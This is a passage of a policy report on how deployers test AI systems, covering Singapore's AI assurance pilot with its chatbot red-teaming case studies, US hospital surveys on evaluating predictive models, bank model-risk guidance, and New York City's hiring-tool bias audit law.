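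IMDA lets each organisation set its own threshold, since a medical application needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry desk. The heater firm might accept wrong answers to 3% of questions about deliveries but no leaked addresses. Even 300 attempts without a leak would be weak evidence that the chatbot never leaks an address, because a chatbot that leaked one in every hundred attempts on average would still have a 5% chance of leaking none in 300.

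Rarer faults take far more prompts to find. Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. In AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, but that many would reveal the fault only about 63% of the time. Nobody could type 92,000 prompts by hand, so testers need the software to find rare faults.

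Once she has a list of failures, the engineer can rewrite the chatbot's instructions herself, but the owner would have to approve disconnecting it from the order records. The vendor may later switch to a different model. In a master's thesis written at the Dutch telecoms company KPN, Retolaza Ardanaz (2026) describes how small changes to a model or its instructions can introduce subtle faults that conventional software tests do not reliably detect. Rerunning 300 saved questions takes little effort if the vendor tells the firm about the change and someone has kept the answers in line with the returns policy.

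### The 2025 pilot

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 and had matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms by May. The deployers included Changi Airport, a public hospital, and several financial institutions and software companies. Five intended their applications for other businesses, which makes them more like the heater firm's vendor than the heater firm. Sixteen of the applications were already live, although seven of these were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve applications served staff and five served the public.

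The rules required an outside firm to test the whole application. Testing only the underlying model or reviewing paperwork did not qualify. Deployers most often wanted to know whether the application was accurate and handled unusual input. Testers used standard benchmarks on only five of the 17 applications. They wrote application-specific test data for nine and simulated unusual situations for ten. Ten testers used their proprietary platforms, so the pilot provides little evidence of how well a deployer could test an application with only Inspect or Moonshot.

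Many of the tests took the deployer and tester a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. At an assumed $80 an hour, 50 to 100 hours would cost $4,000 to $8,000. The computing seems to have cost little. In the invented example of the heater firm, testing prevented only $5,000 of expected harm a year, so a firm of that size might reasonably decline to do this much testing, while an airport could justify far more. Later rounds should cost less because the deployer can reuse its questions and its connection to the tester's software.

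Finding or creating suitable test data was difficult in 13 of the 17 cases, making it by far the most common problem. Confidentiality and privacy rules caused difficulty in five cases, as did slow or limited connections to the application, and getting time from the deployer's own experts was hard in four. These problems arose even though specialists were already involved, so free expertise removes only part of the capacity barrier. An outside tester can bring software and experience of how chatbots fail, but has to ask for the deployer's records and cannot make a busy manager spend an afternoon marking answers.

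AI Verify Foundation does not say in the main report who paid the testers, but some evidently worked for free. In *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), a guide to the programme that followed, AI Verify Foundation tells applicants that testers may seek commercial business, particularly if they have already done a free test. The pilot gave testers real applications to practise on and possible future customers, which may have been enough reason to work unpaid.

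### Three of the tests

The test most like the heater firm's involved Fourtitude, which builds a customer-service chatbot for large businesses and government agencies. Fourtitude was concerned that a model trained overseas might not respect racial, cultural and religious sensitivities in Malaysia. It supplied 68 prompts on these subjects, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025). Its tester, AIDX, used software to apply ten attack methods to each prompt, producing 680 more.

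The project lasted about three weeks, and the foundation lists eleven days of work. The first run of the tests took one day. Discussing the project and connecting the two systems took three, devising and running extra tests took another three, and analysis and the report took the other four. The companies still found it hard to tell whether a refusal was a successful defence or just unhelpful. They also postponed testing accuracy, although Fourtitude had made it a priority and a shop would probably want to test it first.

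Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about things like check-in and transport. One of its two testers, the Paris firm PRISM Eval, sent it about 27,000 hostile prompts. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025), the airport and PRISM Eval each spent about 50 hours on this testing, and the chatbot's developer needed roughly a week to build and test a connection for it. Partway through, PRISM Eval upgraded its platform, and the existing scripts stopped working.

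The second tester, Guardrails AI, simulated about 100 conversations on each topic and used three automatic graders to look for made-up answers, toxic language and needless refusals. The graders needed three or four rounds of adjustment to match the criteria agreed with the airport. The industry had no robustness standards for public-service chatbots, so the airport had to judge PRISM Eval's results for AskMax against its own expectations.

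Changi General Hospital was testing an application that summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends when a patient should next be examined. The hospital had already tried a popular open-source tool that scores summaries. Such scores can give every fact equal weight, but AI Verify Foundation points out that one wrong fact, such as the number of polyps, may make the whole summary useless. The hospital and the consultancy SoftServe instead checked eight facts and the final recommendation against experts' answers for about 100 past reports.

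This took about 30 hours, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025). The application sometimes got a fact wrong but still gave the right recommendation, so checking only the recommendations would have missed these errors. The testers' code lacked rules for a few unusual cases, so the answer key needed checking too. Improving the application further would have required experts to label more reports, but the experts were busy.

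### Volunteers and the firms that stayed away

The organisers chose not to see the results, so they could not publish how many faults the testers found or how many the deployers fixed. The main report also does not record how much testing each organisation had done before, though the hospital had already begun. All 17 organisations had volunteered, which suggests they saw some value in testing before the help arrived. The pilot added to that value by giving them a public case study while keeping embarrassing results private. In terms of the adoption condition, it lowered staff cost and raised commercial gain.

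The pilot therefore suggests that willing organisations can use specialist help, and that many of them need it. To estimate how many unwilling organisations would accept it, we would need to know how many deployers heard about the offer and ignored it, but the main report does not include that figure.

In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Testing can last up to three months, and participants may choose not to involve regulators. Testers may charge, and the organisers said they were working towards paying part of the fee. The AI Verify Foundation requires each application to add something new to its body of knowledge. That requirement makes sense for research, but it makes the programme less suited to helping ordinary deployers, most of whose chatbots are nothing new.

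By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total appears to combine the pilot's 17 with 13 new ones. The new ones included a retailer's chatbot that answers customers' questions from approved company FAQs, so the novelty requirement has not excluded every ordinary use. But 13 tests in ten months is very few compared with the number of businesses that now use chatbots.

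The pilot would be hard to expand quickly because it takes so much of specialists' time. One of the new cases was a system from ST Engineering that analyses news and other media for misinformation. AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust* puts the company's share of the work at 18 days, including a week spent choosing and installing safety filters, and the tester's at 29, of which only about seven were spent running the tests. Standard safety tests look for openly harmful content, but ST Engineering wanted to know whether the system's analysis was neutral and measured in tone, so the two companies had to define for themselves what counted as a failure.

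Singapore is also trying to make good testers easier to find. In May 2026 it announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, which would start by the third quarter of the year, according to the Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). It has also proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says the standard should make results easier to compare. Both measures would help a deployer that already wants a test to buy a competent one.

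AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) shows that three of the original 17 deployers returned with new testers. Changi General Hospital and the technology company NCS brought different applications. Fourtitude brought a customer-service chatbot again, and this time it tested the accuracy it had earlier put off. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* (2025) lists made-up answers and data leaks among the risks Fourtitude tested. It is unknown whether the other 14 kept testing, since they could have done so privately without appearing in the compendium.

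Testing an AI system once with a visiting specialist is easier than testing it routinely. AI Verify Foundation reports that continuous checks at Changi General Hospital would have required either significant work to build them into the existing software or extra steps for the staff who used it.

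## Model testing in hospitals and banks

Since 2023, thousands of American hospitals have answered survey questions about whether they test predictive models on their own patients' data, a far larger sample than Singapore's 17 volunteers. American banks have worked under federal guidance on testing models since 2011, and examiners can ask to see the results. Both sectors use models that other companies built, and in both a wrong prediction can hurt someone outside the organisation. Hospitals have had much less supervision of their testing, so comparing the two sectors might show what supervision adds.

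### How many hospitals test

A predictive model in a hospital typically scores each patient's risk of something such as a fall, a missed appointment or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model often comes with the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' notes. A model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another, where the patients are older or the nurses record symptoms differently. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating healthcare AI, gives the example of a sepsis model from Epic, a large EHR vendor. In an outside test, the model scored 0.63, far below the score Epic had advertised. On this scale, 1 means that the model always ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

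In January 2025, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues published a study in *Health Affairs* of how hospitals test predictive models. They used 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias, for instance whether false alarms were more common for patients of one race than another.

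Federal researchers later published results from the 2024 survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). They found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those hospitals, 82% evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Comparing these figures with Nong's suggests that accuracy testing rose by 21 percentage points in a year and bias testing by 30.

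Most of that apparent rise comes from different ways of counting. Hospitals could answer that they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models, and the 82% and 74% include hospitals that had evaluated only a few. Nong's percentages are close to the federal figures for hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models in 2023, so the federal "all or most" figures are the ones to compare across years.

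| Hospitals using predictive AI that evaluated it on their own data | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, some or few models | 17% | 11% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, some or few models | 29% | 17% |
| Monitoring after introduction, all or most models | – | 58% |
| Monitoring after introduction, some or few models | – | 20% |

On this count, accuracy testing rose by 8 points and bias testing by 13. The share of hospitals that tested at least one model barely changed, rising from 80% to 82% for accuracy and from 73% to 74% for bias. The growth therefore seems to have come from hospitals that already tested some models and began testing more of them. Part of it could also reflect which hospitals responded, since the response rate fell from 58% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, although Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct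 for this.

The share of hospitals that test their models also depends on which hospitals are in the sample. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) included hospitals that used predictive models outside their EHR. In that wider group, 66% had evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy in 2024, and 53% for bias. About 47% did both and also monitored most or all of their models in use, while 33% did none of the three consistently.

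Very few hospitals say they test none of their models. In the 2024 survey, about 3% said none had been evaluated for accuracy, and 15% did not know. For bias, about 5% said none had been evaluated, and 21% did not know. The person answering was usually the chief information officer, and only 41% of hospitals made IT staff accountable for evaluation, so some of the hospitals that did not know may well have tested their models without that person's knowledge. But a hospital is poorly placed to act on test results if its head of technology does not know whether anyone has tested the models.

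As in the company surveys, the respondents also decided for themselves what counts as an evaluation.

### Which hospitals test

Nong's team found that hospitals tested more often if they had high operating margins, belonged to a multi-hospital system or had developed their own models. The percentages below, from the federal data, show some of these differences in more detail. They again appear to count hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

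| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Member of a system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Under 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 64% | 75% | 47% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 60% | 72% | 38% | 55% |
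| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| Uses the leading EHR vendor | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Uses another EHR vendor | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |

Independent hospitals clearly did not keep pace with the improvement at hospitals in systems. Their rate fell by three points, but only about 170 of those in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, too few for a fall of that size to mean much. Size made much less difference than system membership. The largest hospitals tested no more often than medium-sized ones, although they presumably employ more analysts.

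Nong's team thought that hospitals that build models test more because building and testing take similar expertise. Someone who can train a model to predict falls can usually measure how often it is wrong. This pattern supports the capacity explanation, but there are other possible reasons for it. A hospital that builds its own model has no vendor to blame if the model fails, and it has to test the model during development anyway.

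For-profit hospitals complicate the point about expertise. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of them using self-developed models fell from 83% to 43%, but the share testing for accuracy only fell from 85% to 83%. They may have kept the analysts who built the earlier models, or their owners may have required testing no matter who developed the model. Only 222 for-profit hospitals responded in 2024, and if a few chains own most of them, decisions at a few head offices could explain the whole result.

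### More staff or more at stake

Higher testing among wealthy hospitals fits both explanations, as it did with large companies, because these hospitals can pay for analysts but also have more to lose. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested that hospitals might skip evaluation because of its cost, or because they lack technical capacity, have no financial incentive, underestimate the harm or believe nobody requires it. These possible reasons include capacity, incentive and information barriers, but the survey's questions on predictive AI did not cover why hospitals skip evaluation.

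Hospitals in a system could test more than independent hospitals even if all of them had the same skills and the same amount to lose. Suppose that testing a sepsis model takes $30,000 of an analyst's time and would save each hospital $5,000 in expected losses. A single hospital would not run the test. A system of ten hospitals could test the model once on their combined records and save $50,000 in expected losses. The staff cost in the adoption condition would fall from $30,000 to $3,000 per hospital. Independent hospitals could get the same saving by sharing a tester, so this part of the gap is a capacity barrier that outside help could remove.

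However, the survey may exaggerate the advantage. Hospitals could count an evaluation that used data from "your hospital or health system", so a single study at a system's headquarters could make ten hospitals look as if they test. That study might also miss a failure at the one rural hospital whose patients differ from the rest.

The change over time gives some further support to the capacity explanation. In 2023 and 2024, all hospitals faced the same news about biased algorithms and the prospect of new federal rules. Hospital systems responded by testing more for bias, while independent hospitals did not. If both were under similar pressure, the independents lacked the means to respond. But the pressure may have differed, because journalists and regulators pay more attention to large systems than to small-town hospitals.

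Customers of the leading EHR vendor also did more local evaluation than other hospitals. A vendor can make local evaluation easier by building it into the software, but this vendor's customers may also be richer or more likely to belong to a hospital system. The brief compares hospitals on one characteristic at a time, so it cannot separate these explanations.

Hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were more likely to report local evaluation than those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong's team suggested that hospitals wrongly regard administrative models as low-risk. At the University of California, San Francisco, clinicians examined a scheduling tool that used ethnicity, financial class, body mass index and other characteristics to predict who would miss an appointment. The software double-booked those patients' slots, so if both patients came,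 each got less time with a clinician. The health system offered flexible appointment times, telehealth visits, and help with transport and childcare instead of double-booking.

Each hospital gave one answer for all its models, so the result compares hospitals that use models for different purposes. It does not show that a given hospital tests its sepsis model and neglects its billing model. A difference like that within one hospital would suggest that the cause is not a shortage of skill, since the same analyst could test both.

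In 2024, some hospitals with little record of testing their predictive models were already using generative AI, while many careful hospitals were evidently waiting. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of hospitals used it within their EHR that year, for example to draft messages or write up consultations. The share was 28% among hospitals that did no consistent testing of their predictive models and 40% among those that did all three kinds of testing. Another 40% of the hospitals that did all three planned to use it within a year.

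A hospital that can install generative AI has some money and technical staff, so a lack of resources doesn't fully explain why it doesn't test. Its vendor may have done most of the installation, though. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 48% of those that got them from their EHR vendor had also adopted generative AI, compared with 12% of the rest. The effort needed to use AI has fallen much faster than the effort needed to test it, because a vendor can switch on a new feature for hundreds of hospitals at once, but each hospital still has to find out whether it works on its own patients.

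### What vendors must disclose to hospitals

From January 2025, federal rules required EHR vendors to supply some of the information that a hospital needs for a local test. The rules applied to federally certified software, which hospitals rely on to take part in certain Medicare programmes. If the software included a predictive tool, the vendor had to apply risk management to the tool and disclose 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them: who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data it learned from and how well it performed.

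Knowing how a vendor developed a model cannot replace a local test, but it makes the test easier to design. If a hospital knows that a vendor developed its fall predictor on patients in large city hospitals, it can start by testing the predictor on its elderly rural patients. Without that information, the hospital's staff have to find the predictor's weak points by trial and error, which is hardest for hospitals with no modellers of their own.

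On 26 October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services finalised the repeal of both requirements. The department's health technology office, ONC, published the new rule on 28 October as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). It takes effect 60 days after publication, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office's proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI as reasons for the repeal. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still repeals the AI disclosure requirements.

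The office may be right that few clinicians read the disclosures. A doctor deciding whether to trust an alert won't look up how the vendor validated it. An analyst planning a local evaluation is a more likely reader, so the value of the disclosures depends on whether the hospital has such an analyst. The available surveys can't show who reads the disclosures, because hospitals answered the latest one between April and September 2024, before the disclosures began.

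In 2024 the department issued a separate federal rule that placed a duty on hospitals themselves, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Hospitals had until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. A hospital could partly meet this duty by asking its vendors about inputs or checking their disclosures, without measuring error rates.

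Nong has proposed direct technical assistance with AI, possibly modelled on the regional extension centres that the federal government once set up to help medical practices and hospitals install electronic records. Such a centre could test models for independent hospitals, which lack a shared tester. If these hospitals then began to test at the same rate as hospitals in systems, with no new penalty, that would be good evidence that limited capacity had been holding them back.

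### How examiners supervise banks' models

Banks used statistical models to decide on loans long before the current wave of AI, and regulators had issued guidance on credit scoring by 1997. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued broader guidance on "model risk", the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Banks call the guidance SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, with a $1 billion asset threshold, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

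Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank first enters it in an inventory that records what the model is for, who is responsible for it and where it is likely to fail. Before the bank uses the model, a validator who did not build it examines its design and data and tests it on past loans that the developer did not use. Later the bank compares the model's predictions with results. If the model predicted that 3% of a group would default and 5% did, the bank has to decide whether to adjust, rebuild or stop using it. The bank keeps monitoring the model because one that worked while interest rates were low may fail when they rise. An examiner can ask for the inventory and the validation report, and check whether anyone acted on what the validator found.

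Regulators call this kind of criticism "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7, says the people doing it need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. Many hospitals have copied part of this arrangement. In 2024, 74% of those using predictive AI made more than one person or body accountable for evaluating it. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) urged hospitals to adopt the banks' "three lines of defense": the staff who use a model, a risk team that monitors it, and auditors who check the results. The hospital survey does not show whether any of those accountable for evaluating a model can stop it if it fails.

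The banking guidance also covers products from vendors. A vendor may refuse to reveal its code or data, but the bank still has to check that the product works, using its own staff or outside help. It can do much of this without the code or data, by comparing the product's predictions with what later happened. A hospital can test an off-the-shelf sepsis model the same way if it has someone to do the analysis.

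Under bank supervision, a bank that skips validating a model risks a penalty if an examiner notices. A common written standard also makes validation cheaper, because a bank need not invent its own method and can hire people who learned the method at another bank. Even if banks do test more than hospitals, the penalty may not be the main reason.

### How well banks comply

There is little public evidence on whether banks do this work well. Examiners' findings about individual banks are confidential, and neither the Federal Reserve's 2026 letter nor the OCC's accompanying bulletin gives the share of banks that validate their models or the number of faults that validators find. The Federal Reserve does describe a comprehensive record of models as "common industry practice", and it is well placed to know because it sees the examination reports. But such a record is also the easiest part of the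 work to produce for an inspector.

Small banks seem to have taken the guidance seriously, perhaps too seriously. *OCC’s Updated Model Risk Management Guidance*, by the accounting firm Bonadio, describes a long-standing problem of people misreading the guidance as prescriptive for community banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), an October bulletin, confirmed that these banks could adjust how and how often they validate models, and that the OCC's guidance did not require them to do so every year. If small banks were paying for yearly validation that nobody had strictly required, the prospect of an examination had changed their behaviour but may not have improved their models. For example, a bank that has a consultant report annually on each of its three simple models could be complying only on paper.

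### The retreat of 2026

The three federal agencies issued new guidance on 17 April 2026 that keeps validation, monitoring and inventories but puts less pressure on banks to comply. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks fall under it only if they rely heavily on complex models or do unusual business. The guidance also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although examiners can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or endangers its finances.

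The agencies left out generative AI and AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves, because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance covers a bank's credit model, for example, but not its customer chatbot. Sullivan & Cromwell note that banks are still generally expected to manage the chatbot's risks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for public comment on how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

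One technical reason to treat generative AI separately is that its output is harder to validate. A bank can check a model's predictions of loan defaults against whether borrowers later default, but somebody has to judge a chatbot's answers, which slowed the testers in Singapore. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) notes that the OCC listed validation among the difficulties of advanced AI because the industry's validation methods are still developing.

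On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI of all kinds. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls should be stricter where a failure could do more damage, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Examiners may look at what a bank has allowed a system to do, how it tested the system and whether anyone can stop it. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks.

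State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, are also paying more attention. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September. An examiner's questions can prompt a bank to test even without a binding rule, as the small banks' annual validations suggest. The effect probably depends on whether bankers expect consequences for a poor answer. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked federal regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

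### What the comparison can show

We can't conclude from this contrast that supervision makes banks test more than hospitals, because nobody has published comparable rates for banks. Even with those rates, the contrast would be hard to interpret, because banks have their own reason to test for some errors. When a credit model approves people who can't repay, the bank loses money, so it has reason to test for that error without any examiner, but when a sepsis model misses a case, the patient suffers first. Banks also bear little of the harm when a model turns down someone who would have repaid. If supervision matters most where the organisation's own interest is weak, it should affect tests for wrongful refusals more than tests for bad loans.

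The two sectors also differ in staff and data. A bank with $30 billion in assets can employ a team of validators, which is harder for the many rural hospitals with fewer than 25 beds. Banks eventually learn whether each borrower repaid. Hospitals have more trouble checking a model's predictions, because a good alert can prevent the outcome it predicted. If a nurse gives antibiotics after a sepsis warning and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the records may make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Testing the model properly therefore takes more skill than comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes.

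Comparing the same organisations before and after a rule change would avoid most of these difficulties, and changes in 2026 make that possible in both sectors. The new banking guidance reduced the threat of criticism but left banks with the same validators and methods. If banks now validate fewer models, the threat was a large part of why they validated them. If they validate as many as before, they must have other reasons, such as concern about their own losses or a settled routine. In hospitals, the repeal of the disclosure rules removes information that made testing easier. If testing falls only among hospitals without their own modellers, that would suggest limited capacity is the cause. Researchers can look for this in later rounds of the hospital survey, but only examiners will be able to see most of what banks do.

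## New York City's bias audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias test from an outside auditor and publish the results. The law gives an unusually direct view of deployers' testing, since banks show their validation reports to examiners in private and hospitals have mostly only answered survey questions about their tests. Employers faced fines for breaking the law but got no help with the audits, so if many had published one, that would have been good evidence that weak incentives had been holding them back. Few have, but the law leaves so much to employers' judgement that outsiders can't tell how many are breaking it.

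### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. These tools use statistics, machine learning or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone. A program that scores CVs could qualify, but a spam filter or a spreadsheet would not.

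The tool must also influence the decision enough. The city's rules cover an employer that relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose two shops rent the same CV scorer. One interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores, while the other gives equal weight to the score, the applicant's experience and a manager's opinion. The law covers only the first shop.

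A covered employer may use the tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must have no financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The audit compares how the tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two. Its main measure is the impact ratio:

> impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

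In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). White applicants have the highest rate of any racial group, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The ratio can change a lot with one selection when a group is small. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3, change nothing and still comply with it, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

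The employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use such a tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the website is enough. The employer need not offer an alternative selection process, but if it does, the notice must explain how to request it.

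The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses a tool without meeting the audit and posting rules counts as a separate violation.

### 391 employers and 18 reports

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for employers' audit reports and notices in October and November 2023. The students searched for up to 30 minutes per employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

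Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no documents and cannot tell whether the employer had to post any. The missing documents therefore don't show that 95% of these employers broke the law. The paper lists seven possible reasons for missing documents, and they suggest quite different barriers.

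| Why an outsider may find nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? | Barrier this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No | None |
| It does not know about the law | Yes, if its tool is covered | Information |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong | Possibly incentive |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool | Capacity |
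| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes | Incentive |
| It sends its notices by email or post | Not for that reason | None |
| It has posted the documents where few people look | Possibly | Possibly incentive |

The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audit reports that the students had missed. The remaining company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. It responded to the law by giving up the risky use instead of testing it, as the heater firm might do under full liability.

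The 23 may well have been right. But an employer that decides the law doesn't apply saves the cost of an audit and doesn't have to explain the decision to anyone. An employer can also move itself outside the law by giving the score less weight. Managers might then read more applications themselves, or the employer might only describe its process differently.

### What the published audits contain

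In the 2025 paper *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, with some reports covering several tools or jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit.

The most common problem, found in 83% of the audits, was that the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, this information was missing for most applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. The tool also selects 20 of another 100 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 100 were women, the selection rate for women would be 65 out of 200, and the ratio would fall to 0.65.

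Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing data could change the published ratios. In the worst case, where all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question and the tool rejected them all, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The paper acknowledges that this is unlikely, but even if those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

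The law's measure for scoring tools can also miss bias, because employers rarely interview everyone who scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top ten scorers, and eight of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

Some reports revealed almost nothing about the tool. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants for a statistically meaningful result, and 16% of reports did so. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores will treat all groups about equally however biased the real tool is, so that audit complied with the law only on paper. Other audits pooled data from several employers, which the law allows. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came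 from the employer that posted the report, so a pooled audit is a poor substitute for a local evaluation.

Wright's team had found only nine impact ratios below 0.8 among 386, which suggested that employers were publishing mainly good results. Gerchick's team found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These findings are more consistent than they appear, because a full audit covers up to 23 groups. If 2.3% of ratios were low and the low ones were spread randomly across audits, about 40% of full audits would contain at least one. Many employers evidently publish a poor result for at least one group.

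Other employers don't publish poor results. Wright and colleagues report interviews from a companion study in which several auditors described clients that had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. These clients had the money, the data and an auditor, so they only had to publish the audit to comply. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

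The yearly requirement also seems to have had a limited effect. Gerchick's team found 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, and the team may have missed some 2024 reports.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city agency

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. Timko and Schmidt describe the review in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI, a consultancy that conducts bias audits and would gain business from stricter enforcement.

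The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when they assessed the companies.

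All 32 companies had already published an audit. The department took their names from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and a company that had published nothing could not have been on those lists. In this review, at least, publishing an audit exposed a company to scrutiny it would otherwise have avoided.

Otherwise the department relied mainly on complaints, and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Better call handling would help, but an employer that breaks the law by not notifying applicants about a tool also keeps them from learning that they have something to complain about.

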